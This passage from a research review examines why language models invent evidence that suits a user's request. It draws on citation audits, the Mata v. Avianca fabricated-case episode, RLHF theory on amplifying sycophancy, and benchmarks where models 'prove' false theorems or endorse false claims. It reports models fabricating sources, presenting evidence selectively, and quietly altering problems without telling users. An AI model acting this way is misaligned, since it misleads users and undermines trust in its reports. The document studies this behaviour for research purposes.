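The reward for abstaining doesn't affect the ratio between inventions. If raters gave 1 to abstention and 0 to every invention, fabrication would fall to about 12% of answers, but the remaining inventions would still favour Valdorin by 1.5 to 1. The ratio does depend on β. If β were 1, the unequal rewards in the table would raise it only to 3.3.

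*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In the example, multiplying prior odds of 1.5 to 1 by evidence worth 4.95 to 1 gives odds of 7.4 to 1. On this view, preference reward builds on conditioning rather than replacing it, so any lean in the SFT model still affects the result. Part of a lean that researchers find in a finished assistant may therefore have been there before any rater saw an answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that a strong penalty for departing from the starting model keeps the update small.

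Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that such training increases agreement with a user's false belief exactly when, among the answers the starting model would give, agreeing ones tend to get larger reward multipliers. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) When they scored answers with public reward models, agreeing answers got a higher average reward than correcting ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so on most prompts the pressure was toward correction.

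The change also scales with q(1 − q), where q is the starting model's share of agreeing answers. That product is 0.25 when the model is evenly split and about 0.01 when it agrees 99% or 1% of the time. If the model gives the same factual answer almost every time, whatever the user thinks, there is almost nothing to amplify. Shapira and colleagues were modelling agreement, but the same algebra applies to invented evidence, and a model's answers are more likely to be split when it has no facts to draw on. If raters do favour welcome answers, the effect should therefore be largest for fabrications.

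All of this describes an ideal that real training only approximates. The formula assumes that training finds the exact optimum, and the analysis of agreement also assumes unlimited preference data.

### Four tests

The *opposed-request test* works better with a third user, who expresses no hope, alongside the believer and the sceptic. For each user, researchers divide the number of supporting fabrications by the number of contradicting ones. If the ratio is 3 for all three users, the model fabricates more positive findings regardless of who is asking. If the ratio is higher for the believer than for the sceptic, the fabrications shift toward what the user hopes to hear.

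The same comparison guards against misreading the preference data. Raters might reward positive findings because they read better, or because the model has had more practice writing them. Preference training would then raise the ratio for the believer and the sceptic alike. A preference for agreement pushes the two ratios apart because, as Shapira and colleagues point out, raters can favour the user's view whichever side of a dispute the user takes.

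How the user expresses the hope matters. Yao and colleagues included a useful model in their prompts: "For reasons of my own, I'm really hoping the answer is" B. This states a wish but gives no reason to think B is correct. They also included a sentence that names an option without endorsing it, to account for the effect of merely mentioning an option. With such an uninformative wish, rewarded guessing predicts that invented answers won't differ between users. Conditioning and preference reward both allow a difference, so this test can't separate those two.

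A *neutral question*, like those Ren and colleagues used to tell lies from guesses, checks what the model knows. If the model reliably says that nobody has tested Valdorin, but lists three trials for a hopeful user, ignorance doesn't explain the invented trials. Conditioning still could, because models often continue text in line with a false premise, even one they would reject if asked directly.

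It also helps to run a condition in which *the truth is unavailable*, so that no knowledge could favour one answer. Liang, Hu and colleagues did this by leaving a product's features out of the data. For Valdorin, researchers could describe a trial of two batches, A and B, give no results, and ask which batch did better. There is no literature on either batch, so the general tilt toward positive findings can't favour one. The letters could still introduce a small bias, which swapping them would cancel. If the fabrications then favour the batch the user is hoping for, an attempt at accuracy can't explain it.

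In a matching condition, the prompt contains the results. If the model stops favoring the user's batch there, better information would fix the problem. If it still reports that the user's batch won, it is contradicting the results it was given. Rewarded guessing can't explain that, because the model could copy the right answer from the prompt.

*Comparing checkpoints* is the only one of these tests that can show when a lean arose. Researchers run the other three tests on the base model, the SFT model and the preference-trained model, with the same requests and the same sampling settings. The settings matter because one of them, the *temperature*, controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. Krishnamurthy gives the equation, which divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. If we treat the Valdorin answers as a choice among three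 tokens, halving the temperature squares their probabilities before rescaling. The ratio of supporting to contradicting answers then rises from 0.30/0.20, or 1.5, to 0.09/0.04, or 2.25, even though the model hasn't changed.

Training can sharpen a model's choices in much the same way. Yao and colleagues guarded against this by comparing sentences on groups of questions that a model had answered with similar firmness. For invented evidence, the request with no stated hope provides a baseline for measuring how much each user's stated hope shifts the answer.

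Base models pose another difficulty because they often don't behave as assistants. A base model given a question may write more questions instead of answering. *Don't Blame The Preferences* filtered out such responses on one benchmark, and on another it gave base models a plain question-and-answer format rather than the chat format. Researchers studying fabrication would need to do the same and report how much they discarded. They could easily mistake an abstention for a failure to answer, and discarding abstentions would make a base model seem more prone to fabrication than it is.

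### What would count against each explanation

Conditioning would not be the full explanation if base models, given requests they could answer coherently, invented the same evidence for believers and sceptics, while later checkpoints invented different evidence for each. It would also be incomplete if the base model already leaned toward the user's view and preference training increased that lean by more than sharpening could explain. Yao and colleagues found deference in every base model, which makes the first result less likely but doesn't rule it out for invented studies.

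Two results would count against rewarded guessing as the explanation. One is that fabrications change to match what the user wants, even when the user's wish carries no information about the right answer. The other is that a model fabricates just as often on questions where neutral questioning shows it knows the answer. Neither would disprove the argument of Kalai and colleagues, who set out to explain why models guess and made no claim about whom the guesses please. Either would mean that something else was selecting among the guesses. Training that rewarded abstention but left the number of fabrications unchanged would challenge their argument directly, but experiments so far suggest that such training reduces fabrications.

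If fabrications follow the user no more closely after preference training than before it, that counts against preference reward as the explanation, even if there are more of them. Some evidence of this kind exists for agreement. *Don't Blame The Preferences* compared three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks. The SFT checkpoints already had at least 92% of the models' score after preference training, and the preference stage raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. None of the benchmarks counted invented evidence, and the results could differ there if the model's behavior is less settled.

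Even a clear rise at the preference stage wouldn't prove that raters rewarded agreement. Blank, Ying and colleagues (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026) trained models on preference data that had nothing to do with sycophancy. The responses came from pairs of teacher models, and the more sycophantic one teacher was relative to the other, the more sycophantic the student became. The effect appeared with DPO and six other training methods. To attribute the rise to raters, researchers would have to show that the preferred answers in the training data were the ones users would welcome. They could then retrain the same model using the same teachers but without that preference, and see whether the lean toward welcome answers goes away.

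## Audits of invented references and court citations

Invented references are among the easiest fabrications to count, because a cited work either exists or doesn't, and public databases list most real works. Researchers have checked hundreds of thousands of references that models wrote on request, and more than a hundred million in published papers. They designed most of these audits to measure how often models invent references, so the evidence on how the request influences fabrication is largely incidental.

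### How an audit works

Auditors collect references, search for each one in bibliographic databases, and classify those that don't match. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, did this by hand. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics suited to first-year students, such as the purpose of Stonehenge, and asked for at least five scholarly sources in each. They searched catalogues, search engines and publishers' sites for all 636 cited works. They counted a wrong journal or date as an error, not a fabrication, if the title and authors roughly matched a real work. By that standard, GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%.

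Those models are long out of date, and newer audits automate the matching. Their results depend heavily on how close a match has to be. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields, collected 69,557 of them, and looked each one up in three databases. The best match received a score out of 100:

score = 100 × (0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement)

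Naser counts any reference scoring below 80 as hallucinated, which gives an overall rate of 41.7%, ranging from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A reference with the right authors and year but only half the words of the title would score 70, so it would count as hallucinated. Of the references counted this way, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. A model with web search looked up 75 references from that range and found that 71 were real. Counting the whole range as real lowers the overall rate to about 17%. Only 6% of the unmatched references bore no detectable resemblance to any indexed work, and many of the rest were closer to recall errors than to fabrications.

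Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, compared only titles and checked their results more thoroughly. They asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, in batches of 10, 20 or 30. Of nearly 332,000 usable references, 50.3% failed to match. The rate ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek's model to 94.9% for Tencent's. The researchers examined 400 of the failures by hand and confirmed 392.

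A rate from one audit is a poor guide to how the same model will do elsewhere. Xu and colleagues put GPT-5's rate at 50.9%. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found 195 invented references among 2,736, or 7.1%, using questions drawn from orthopaedic guidelines and the ordinary consumer version. The two studies differed in subject, prompt and software, so nobody can attribute the gap to any one of these.

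### Inventions that reach print

Long before ChatGPT, some references in published papers couldn't be matched to a known work because of typing errors, obscure sources and faulty text extraction. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this earlier rate as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and a sample of journal articles. By August 2025, the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on a biology server to 1.91% on one for social science and law. They estimated that these collections would contain 146,932 invented references for 2025, assuming the trend continued to December. The method can't identify which references a model invented, and it covers only titles that don't exist.

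In a biomedical audit of similar size, published in *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz and colleagues found only 4,046 fabricated references, in 2,810 papers. They counted individual cases instead of estimating an excess. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), they also checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number, the standard identifiers for articles, so they could have missed inventions without one. Both audits found a steep rise from mid-2024. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reported that, in Topaz's data, about one paper in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a nonexistent work, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023.

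Audits of single fields show the same growth. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three computational linguistics conferences over two years, most of them from 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of one computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

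Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that invented references were spread thinly across many papers rather than concentrated in a few worthless ones. They suggest that models give authors a mixture of real and invented references, and that authors adopt some without checking. If so, published references are a poor guide to what the models produced, because they include only the ones authors chose to keep.

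### What the inventions take from the request

Audits that collect references directly from the models avoid that problem because they count everything the model wrote. In one such audit, Walters and Wilder judged all 636 works, real or invented, at least broadly relevant to their topics. Only 2% of the invented articles named a journal that doesn't exist.

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, describe how models assembled references to nonexistent publications from parts that each looked right. The models recombined surnames from the relevant field into author lists that belong to no actual paper, paired well-known journals and conferences with titles that never appeared there, and closely paraphrased real titles.

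Xu and colleagues included example papers in their prompt, and none of the references Grok 4 gave on artificial intelligence matched a real paper. Most combined parts of the examples. A user who asks for references has no use for scrambled versions of papers already in the prompt, so these inventions follow the wording of the request without serving its purpose. We would expect this kind of result from conditioning on the prompt, but not from an effort to please the user.

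A medical audit seems to contradict the finding that invented references fit the topic. In *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, Aljamaan, Temsah and colleagues (2024) asked six chatbots for ten references on each of ten medical prompts. One chatbot gave none, and they scored the other five on seven items, including title, authors, date and relevance. The references failed most often on relevance, in 308 of 500 cases, compared with 169 for title.

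However, a reference failed the relevance item if the prompt's keywords were missing from its title, abstract and keyword list. Elicit and SciSpace, two tools built for searching the literature, gave no wrong titles, yet they failed on relevance 58 and 60 times out of 100. Real papers therefore account for at least 118 of the 308 failures. An invented paper also has no abstract or keyword list to search, so it can pass only on its title. The audit doesn't show that invented references stray from the topic, but it does show that two reasonable measures of topical fit can give very different results. "Broadly relevant" in Walters and Wilder's sense is an easy standard to meet.

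Completion fit is easier to measure. Naser put the same questions to the ten models without asking for references, and none of the 3,030 responses contained a recognizable citation. Naser concludes that the request induces the fabrication. This is true of fabricated citations, since a model that cites nothing can't cite a nonexistent paper. But the audit didn't check the models' other statements, so it doesn't show that they were more truthful when nobody asked for sources. It also used a stricter rule for detecting citations in these responses, to avoid false alarms.

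Zhao, Tang and Qian tested how extra demands affect the references that models give. They put 144 questions to four models without web access and asked for a paragraph and a reference list each time. The basic prompt asked for five references. The second restricted the references to a range of publication years, and the third asked for eight references organized as a survey of the field. The fourth told the model not to claim access to memorized training documents. This made little difference by itself. The fifth combined these three demands. The table gives the percentage of references that the databases confirmed.

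| Model | Basic prompt | Restricted years | Survey | All demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1 | 11.9 | 47.5 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o | 23.5 | 1.9 | 20.3 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

The remaining references weren't all fabrications. The matching left 36% to 61% of references unresolved in almost every condition. The researchers checked 35 unresolved references by hand and found that 16 were invented, 4 were real, and 15 were still uncertain.

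Under the year restriction, the models still gave almost exactly five references per question, and at most 2.6% fell outside the permitted years. GPT-4o obeyed the restriction nearly perfectly, yet only about one in fifty of its references could be confirmed in the databases. The lists are a very pure example of completion fit, because they met the specification in number, format and date even though most of the references were not real.

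It's less clear that the restriction itself caused the extra invention. Every range ended in 2025, and the typical range covered five years, so the models had to cite recent work, which their training data covers least. Restricting the dates to the 1990s would separate the two explanations. Asking for more doesn't always make matters worse, since Claude Sonnet's share of confirmed references rose with the survey prompt. Xu and colleagues likewise found that batch size had no consistent effect on the rate of invention. But at a constant rate, a user who asks for thirty references still gets three times as many invented ones as a user who asks for ten.

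Some models give fewer references when they might otherwise invent them. In Naser's audit, GPT-5-mini produced less than half as many references as the older GPT-4o-mini from identical prompts, and a much smaller share failed to match. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions about this skin condition. The other two models consistently supplied references, but 10% to 58% were fabricated, depending on the model and question set. Completion fit evidently varies with how developers train a model, although these comparisons can't show which stage of training made the difference.

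### What else shapes them

Much of the variation in invented references between requests tracks how much the model is likely to know about the topic. In Naser's audit, the share of unmatched references rose from 26.6% in language processing and AI, which appear constantly in models' training text, to 50.1% in structural engineering, where much of the literature requires a subscription. Naser also describes an experiment by Jake Linardon and colleagues, in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. A person asking about either condition wants real references, so familiarity explains this result better than what the user hoped for.

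Publication year is even more strongly associated with failed matches. Xu and colleagues found that 27.6% of the references that the models dated to 2000 failed to match, compared with 98.8% of those dated to 2025. Most of the models came out during 2025 and could have seen few papers from that year in training, so a 2025 date alone is almost enough to show that a reference given from memory is invented.

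Naser compared requests for "recent and influential" references with requests for "seminal and foundational" ones. Requests for recent work produced more unmatched references in all ten models, 74.1% against 55.0% overall. Both figures are higher than the audit's total of 41.7%, so they must describe only part of the data. The consistent direction is more informative than the exact percentages. The wording clearly matters, but probably because it asks for papers from a period the model knows less about.

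Zhao, Wang and colleagues also tried to match the authors named in invented references to real researchers. These names were 22.2% less likely to match anyone than names in real references. The researchers who did match were more prominent, with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those credited in comparable real references. Because the matching accepted a researcher only if the citing paper was close to that person's own work, these matches can't also serve as evidence that invented references name people who work on the citing paper's topic.

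Real references in the same papers also leaned toward prominent researchers. Famous names appear more often in training text, which is enough to explain why a model would produce them. A rater might also find a familiar name reassuring, but an audit of finished papers cannot detect that.

Finally, much of the content of invented references is due to chance. Naser gave each model the same prompt three times. References that appeared in only one of the three answers matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared in two or more. A model tends to repeat a real paper because it has learned it, whereas an invented one usually changes from one answer to the next. The request seems to set the subject, number and format of the invented references but leave many of the details open. A single invented study that favours the user is therefore very weak evidence that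 fabrications lean toward what the user wants. A useful comparison needs many answers to each version of a request.

### The requests behind *Mata v. Avianca*

Court records sometimes contain the whole conversation that led to an invented source. The best-known example is the 2023 opinion in which a federal judge sanctioned two New York lawyers and their firm (Castel, in *Mata v. Avianca*). Their client, Roberto Mata, said that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. The airline asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year deadline set by a treaty, the Montreal Convention. His lawyers needed legal authority to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused, or *tolled*, the deadline. One of them, Steven Schwartz, had limited access to federal cases through his firm's research service, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine.

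Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to "argue" that bankruptcy tolls the limit under the convention. ChatGPT described the law in general terms, said the answer depended on the country where the suit was filed, and then stated that bankruptcy does toll the limit, without citing any cases. Schwartz next asked for case law supporting this, then for specific federal decisions that had tolled the limit because an airline was bankrupt, then for "more cases", and for cases in which the convention had allowed tolling. Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up."

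Schwartz's first request already stated the conclusion he wanted, and ChatGPT supplied it without inventing a case. It invented cases only when he asked for cases. References also appeared only on request in Naser's control condition, though Schwartz's one conversation can't show that the same thing would happen every time.

The most prominent invention was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of a federal appeals court. It dealt with the convention's time limit and the effect of a bankruptcy stay, the exact combination Schwartz had asked about. It named three real judges, though one sat on a different court, and its docket number belonged to another case. But the opinion began with a claim over a man's death and continued with a passenger who had lost his seat to overbooking, and the type of bankruptcy changed partway through. Castel called its legal analysis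 "gibberish". Several of the decisions it cited didn't exist either.

A second invented case, *Miller v. United Airlines*, was built around a real crash in 1991. The flight was domestic, but the supposed opinion applied a treaty on international travel. It also said that United had filed for bankruptcy in December 1992. Castel found no public record of a United bankruptcy around that time, though the airline appears to have filed ten years later. Schwartz had asked about bankrupt airlines, so his request seems to have affected the supposed facts of the case as well as the legal point.

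*Petersen v. Iran Air* was an imperfect fit because, as Castel describes it, the case had little to do with bankruptcy. It discussed whether state courts share jurisdiction with federal ones, confused the District of Columbia with the state of Washington, and cited itself as a precedent. It may have suited another of Mata's arguments, that New York law set the time limit.

Schwartz eventually asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It said that the case existed and that he could find it in the standard legal databases. A single reply doesn't establish what the model "believed" in Ren and colleagues' sense. Models are also poor at checking whether references are real. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references from published papers, half of them invalid, and asked which were valid. With web search, the models averaged 38% correct, worse than guessing.

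The invented cases in *Mata* therefore have topical and completion fit, and at least some appear to have directional fit. But nearly every request named the wanted conclusion, so a model that was only continuing the text could have produced these cases. ChatGPT might have invented decisions that refused to toll the time limit just as readily if the airline's lawyers, who had the opposite interest, had asked for them, but the opinion records requests from only one side.

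### The court database and selection by users

*Mata* was an early case among many. The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). On 12 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to a blog post by the vendor Vaquill. Invented citations are the most common type of hallucination in these cases, followed by problems such as misrepresented precedents and false quotations (Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026)).

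These totals measure how often courts catch the problem. They don't show whether the invented authorities favoured the party that filed them. It would be surprising if most did not, but the reason could be the lawyers. A lawyer who receives five invented cases, three helpful and two harmful, will probably file the helpful ones. The effect of this selection is easy to write down:

supporting ÷ contradicting, as filed = (supporting ÷ contradicting, as generated) × (share of supporting cases kept ÷ share of contradicting cases kept)

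Suppose a model has no bias toward the user's side and invents 50 cases for each side of an argument. If lawyers keep 80% of the cases that help their clients and 4% of those that hurt them, they file 40 helpful cases and 2 harmful ones. The filed cases then favour the clients by 20 to 1 because of the lawyers' selection alone.

The way invented cases are detected may add to the imbalance. A case enters the database only after someone notices it is invented, and opposing lawyers have the most reason to look up cases that hurt their side. In *Mata*, the airline's lawyers were the first to report that they couldn't find the cases.

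Selection also affects the audits of published papers. Authors who ask a model for references will tend to delete those that are off topic or contradict their argument, so the invented references that get published should fit their papers better than the ones the model first offered. Authors may also be more willing to trust a reference with a famous name, which could account for some of the prominence that Zhao, Wang and colleagues found, including among the real references in the same papers.

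Complete conversation logs would remove part of this problem, because researchers could compare everything the model invented, including suggestions the lawyer discarded, with what the lawyer filed. In most cases they would still have requests from only one side, and lawyers tend to ask for the conclusion they want. Experiments that plant false legal premises give researchers more control over the request.

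Audits in which researchers prompt the models avoid selection by users, but they lack the comparison needed to show whether fabrications lean toward the answer a user seems to want. Walters and Wilder, Naser, and Xu and colleagues asked for references on a topic or in a field. Zhao, Tang and Qian came closer by asking questions such as "What evidence supports...", which suggest a wanted answer. However, they didn't ask the opposite questions or check whether the references supported the claims.

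Their design could serve as an opposed-request test with only modest changes, since researchers could reword each question to ask for evidence against the claim or for evidence in general. The models in that audit already wrote a paragraph with each reference list, so coders could often tell what an invented study was supposed to have found. The real references in the same answers would provide a baseline. If the literature leans one way, the real references should too, and the interesting result would be invented references that lean further toward the user's request than the real ones do.

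Some of the requests should only hint at the wanted conclusion, and each request would need many answers. The cost of running the models is unlikely to be an obstacle, since Xu and colleagues paid about $800 for their 22,800 requests.

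## Experiments with false premises, nonexistent things and missing inputs

Schwartz asked ChatGPT for cases that might have existed, and researchers in the citation audits asked for references on subjects with plenty of real ones. Experimenters can instead make requests that can't be fulfilled truthfully, such as for a proof of a false theorem, a description of an animal that doesn't exist, or a reading of a chart they never attached. The only right response is to correct the request or abstain, so any substantive answer is at least partly made up. The Valdorin request is of this kind because there are no studies to find.

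### Proofs of false theorems

Mathematics suits these experiments because no model can find a valid proof of a false statement. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) started with more than 600 problems from 2025 high-school competitions, which most models were unlikely to have seen in training. They gave GPT-5-mini the problems with their solutions and told it to change the endings so that each problem required a proof of something false.

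One example in their instructions alters a problem about the equation 7^x + 13^y = 2^z. Its only solution in natural numbers is x = 3, y = 2, z = 9, but the altered problem asks for a proof that there are at least two. Other alterations asked for a counterexample that doesn't exist or a winning strategy from a losing position. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then reworded the false statements to make them more plausible and threw out any that were meaningless or too easy to spot, which left 504 problems.

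A response could disprove the false statement and recover the original theorem, recover the original without disproving the false version, notice the falsehood without recovering the original, or "prove" the false statement. Petrov and colleagues counted only the last as sycophantic. GPT-5-mini classified the responses by majority vote over three attempts and agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of 250. It didn't have to check any proofs, since a proof of a false statement must be wrong.

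| Model | Solved the original (%) | "Proved" the false version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2 | 29.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.4 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.2 | 37.5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 51.6 | 40.0 |
| Grok 4 | 46.8 | 43.4 |
| o4-mini | 43.8 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.5 | 55.6 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 32.3 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6 | 65.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 48.4 | 70.2 |

Models that solved more of the original problems tended to accept fewer false ones (correlation −0.62). DeepSeek-V3.1 was an exception, with the third-best score on the originals and the worst on the false versions.

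"Sycophantic" is a strong word for this behaviour. Models also write flawed proofs of true theorems, and even GPT-5 failed on more than 40% of the original problems, so some of the false proofs may be ordinary errors. The prompt also told the models to write a proof. In competitions and textbooks, "show that" nearly always introduces a true statement, so the request is itself fairly good evidence that the statement is true. A model that goes along with it may just be assuming the problem is sound. The rates do establish completion fit, because the user asked for a proof and the models very often supplied one where none could exist.

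Training on examples of good behaviour helped only a little. Petrov and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a selection of its own responses. In about 90% of these, it had refuted a false statement and recovered the true one. Its rate of false proofs fell from 55.6% to 51.0%.

### Claims from new research papers

By spring 2026, the leading models had nearly perfect scores on some of the competitions that supplied BrokenMath's problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform that keeps adding harder tests and is run partly by the research group behind BrokenMath. For one of these tests, BrokenArXiv, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview takes a result from the abstract of a recent paper and writes a plausible statement that contradicts it, for instance by reversing an implication or restating a conjecture that the paper disproves. About 50 statements remain each month after automatic filtering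 and human review. The tested model receives only the instruction "Try to prove the following statement", followed by the false claim.

A model gets full marks for recognizing that the claim is false, but also for admitting that it can't find a proof. Ignorance is therefore no excuse on this test, because a model that has no idea whether the claim is true can still score 100%. Quietly proving a slightly different statement earns half marks, and "proving" the claim as given earns nothing. (A repaired statement loses a mark if it still contradicts the original result.)

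Because quiet repairs earned half marks, a score gives only a range for the rate of false proofs. If *s* is the score as a fraction, the share of answers that earned nothing is between 1 − 2*s* (or zero, if that is negative) and 1 − *s*. It is at the low end if as many marks as possible came from quiet repairs, and at the high end if none did. The table gives this range, along with each model's score on ordinary research questions drawn from the same kind of paper.

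| Model | BrokenArXiv score (%) | Answers that earned nothing (%) | Research questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7 | 0–28 | 74.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7 | 25–62 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 16.2 | 68–84 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 14.2 | 72–86 | 59.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 13.7 | 73–86 | 56.2 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 9.2 | 82–91 | 45.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 | 91–96 | 58.0 |

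GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were almost equally good at research questions, but Gemini claimed far more false proofs, whatever the mix of half marks. Mathematical ability can't explain the gap. It probably comes from how the developers trained the models, though we can't tell from the scores which part of the training is responsible.

The results also go out of date quickly. The score nearly doubled between OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The rates in this table may be a poor guide to models released since.

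Letting the models check their work helped some much more than others. On the statements from March 2026, up to two rounds of criticism and revision raised Gemini's score from 13.8% to 34.8% and Step 3.5 Flash's from 7.1% to 27.8%, but GLM 5.1's only from 12.1% to 12.5%. The researchers found that the models mostly tried to patch the flawed proof when they should have given up on the statement.

### Not knowing and going along

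A model may support a false claim because it can't detect that the claim is false, or because the request leads it to support the claim even though it could detect this. Asking the model about the same claim in neutral words helps to distinguish these causes.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested models on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They varied how strongly the user presupposed each claim, using a five-step scale that Navreet Kaur and colleagues had devised for health questions in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions* (2023). For example, at the lowest step, the user asks whether the Great Sphinx lies east of the Nile, which is false. At the middle step, the user calls the claim widely accepted and asks for further evidence, and at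 the highest, the user demands a comprehensive report confirming it. A second model classified each response as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing or neutral.

The table shows how often four models disagreed with false claims. The models were tested in December 2025 and January 2026 with reasoning switched on. The last column shows the share of disagreements under the neutral question that were lost under the demand.

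| Model | Neutral question (%) | Request for evidence (%) | Demand for a report (%) | Disagreements lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2 | 66.7 | 63.3 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 76.4 | 58.8 | 30 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 78.9 | 67.9 | 52.9 | 33 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78.8 | 63.4 | 29.6 | 62 |

When the wording was neutral, all four models failed to reject a similar share of the false claims (16% to 21%), possibly because they didn't know the claims were false. The demand raised that rate by between 16 percentage points (GPT-5 Mini) and 49 (GPT-OSS 20B). Models with similar knowledge can evidently differ widely in how easily a request overrides it.

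The same demand made the models more likely to endorse true claims. GPT-OSS 20B agreed with 63.8% of them when asked neutrally and 81.2% when told to write a report. The demand increased agreement with the claim in the request whether or not it was true, so it improved accuracy only when the claim was true.

The scale mixes the user's confidence with a change of task. The middle step adds only a confident user who wants evidence, while the top step also changes the task from answering a question to writing a document that supports a claim. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS 20B, the change of task caused a larger drop than the user's confidence did. For GPT-5 Mini, most of the drop came at the middle step.

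Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim, along with the reasoning before each response. In 57% of cases the model expressed uncertainty while reasoning. In 43% it chose to present evidence selectively, leave out contrary evidence or misrepresent facts. About 12% of the responses contained fabricated evidence, almost always when the user had asked for a written document. Such requests made up half the sample, so roughly a quarter of the responses to them contained fabricated evidence. Similarly, in *Mata* and in Naser's audit, models invented sources when someone asked for them.

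BrokenMath offers a rougher way to make the same separation. Petrov and colleagues found that, on problems that called for proofs, GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false versions of theorems it had proved and 47.7% of the false versions of theorems it hadn't. The figures were 37.1% and 62.5% for o4-mini, and 55.6% and 83.5% for Qwen3-235B. Most of the other models also showed a sizeable gap, but GPT-OSS-120B (42.4% and 43.2%) and Grok 4 (41.0% and 45.6%) showed little or none.

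The difficulty effect suggests that ignorance and the pressure to do what the user asks both contribute to false proofs. If GPT-5 had accepted every false version at the rate it did for theorems it could prove, its overall rate on these problems would have been 21.5% instead of 38.9%. So a little under half of its false proofs are associated with being unable to solve the original problem, and the rest would remain even if it could solve everything. This estimate probably overstates the role of ignorance in one respect, because the request may also have more influence when a hard problem leaves the model with less to go on. It probably understates that role in another, because a model that proves a theorem in one conversation won't necessarily recognize in another that an altered version is false.

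Changing the instructions gives cleaner evidence because it doesn't change what the model knows. When Petrov and colleagues told the models to check that a problem was correct before solving it, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs fell by about half, or 34.1 percentage points, from 70.2%. The model could already spot those errors. Most of the improvement came from responses that corrected the statement and proved the true version, often without telling the user about the correction.

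MathArena's data allow a similar check. In a variant of BrokenArXiv, the researchers explicitly allowed models to disprove each statement and asked for a verdict of true or false. They used the 56 false statements from March 2026 and the 56 true ones behind them. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview identified 60.7% of the false statements and wrongly rejected at most 18.7% of the true ones. If we subtract that 18.7% as lucky guesses, Gemini could recognize about 42% of the false statements. But when asked to prove the same statements, it scored 13.8%, so it must have received no credit on at least 72% of them. The 42% and the 72% must overlap, so on at least one statement in seven, Gemini apparently offered a proof of something it could have recognized as false.

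The same calculation is inconclusive for GLM 5.1 and Step 3.5 Flash. Their verdicts were right 56.3% and 46.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, so ignorance could explain all their false proofs.

Small models may often be in that position. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, tested an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 200 true and 200 false mathematical statements. It labelled 38.0% of the false statements and 38.5% of the true ones as false. They then trained it on matched pairs of true and false statements, with a reward for the right verdict. Afterwards it rejected 79.0% of the false statements but also 51.5% of the true ones, so it had become better at telling them apart but also more likely to reject statements of either kind.

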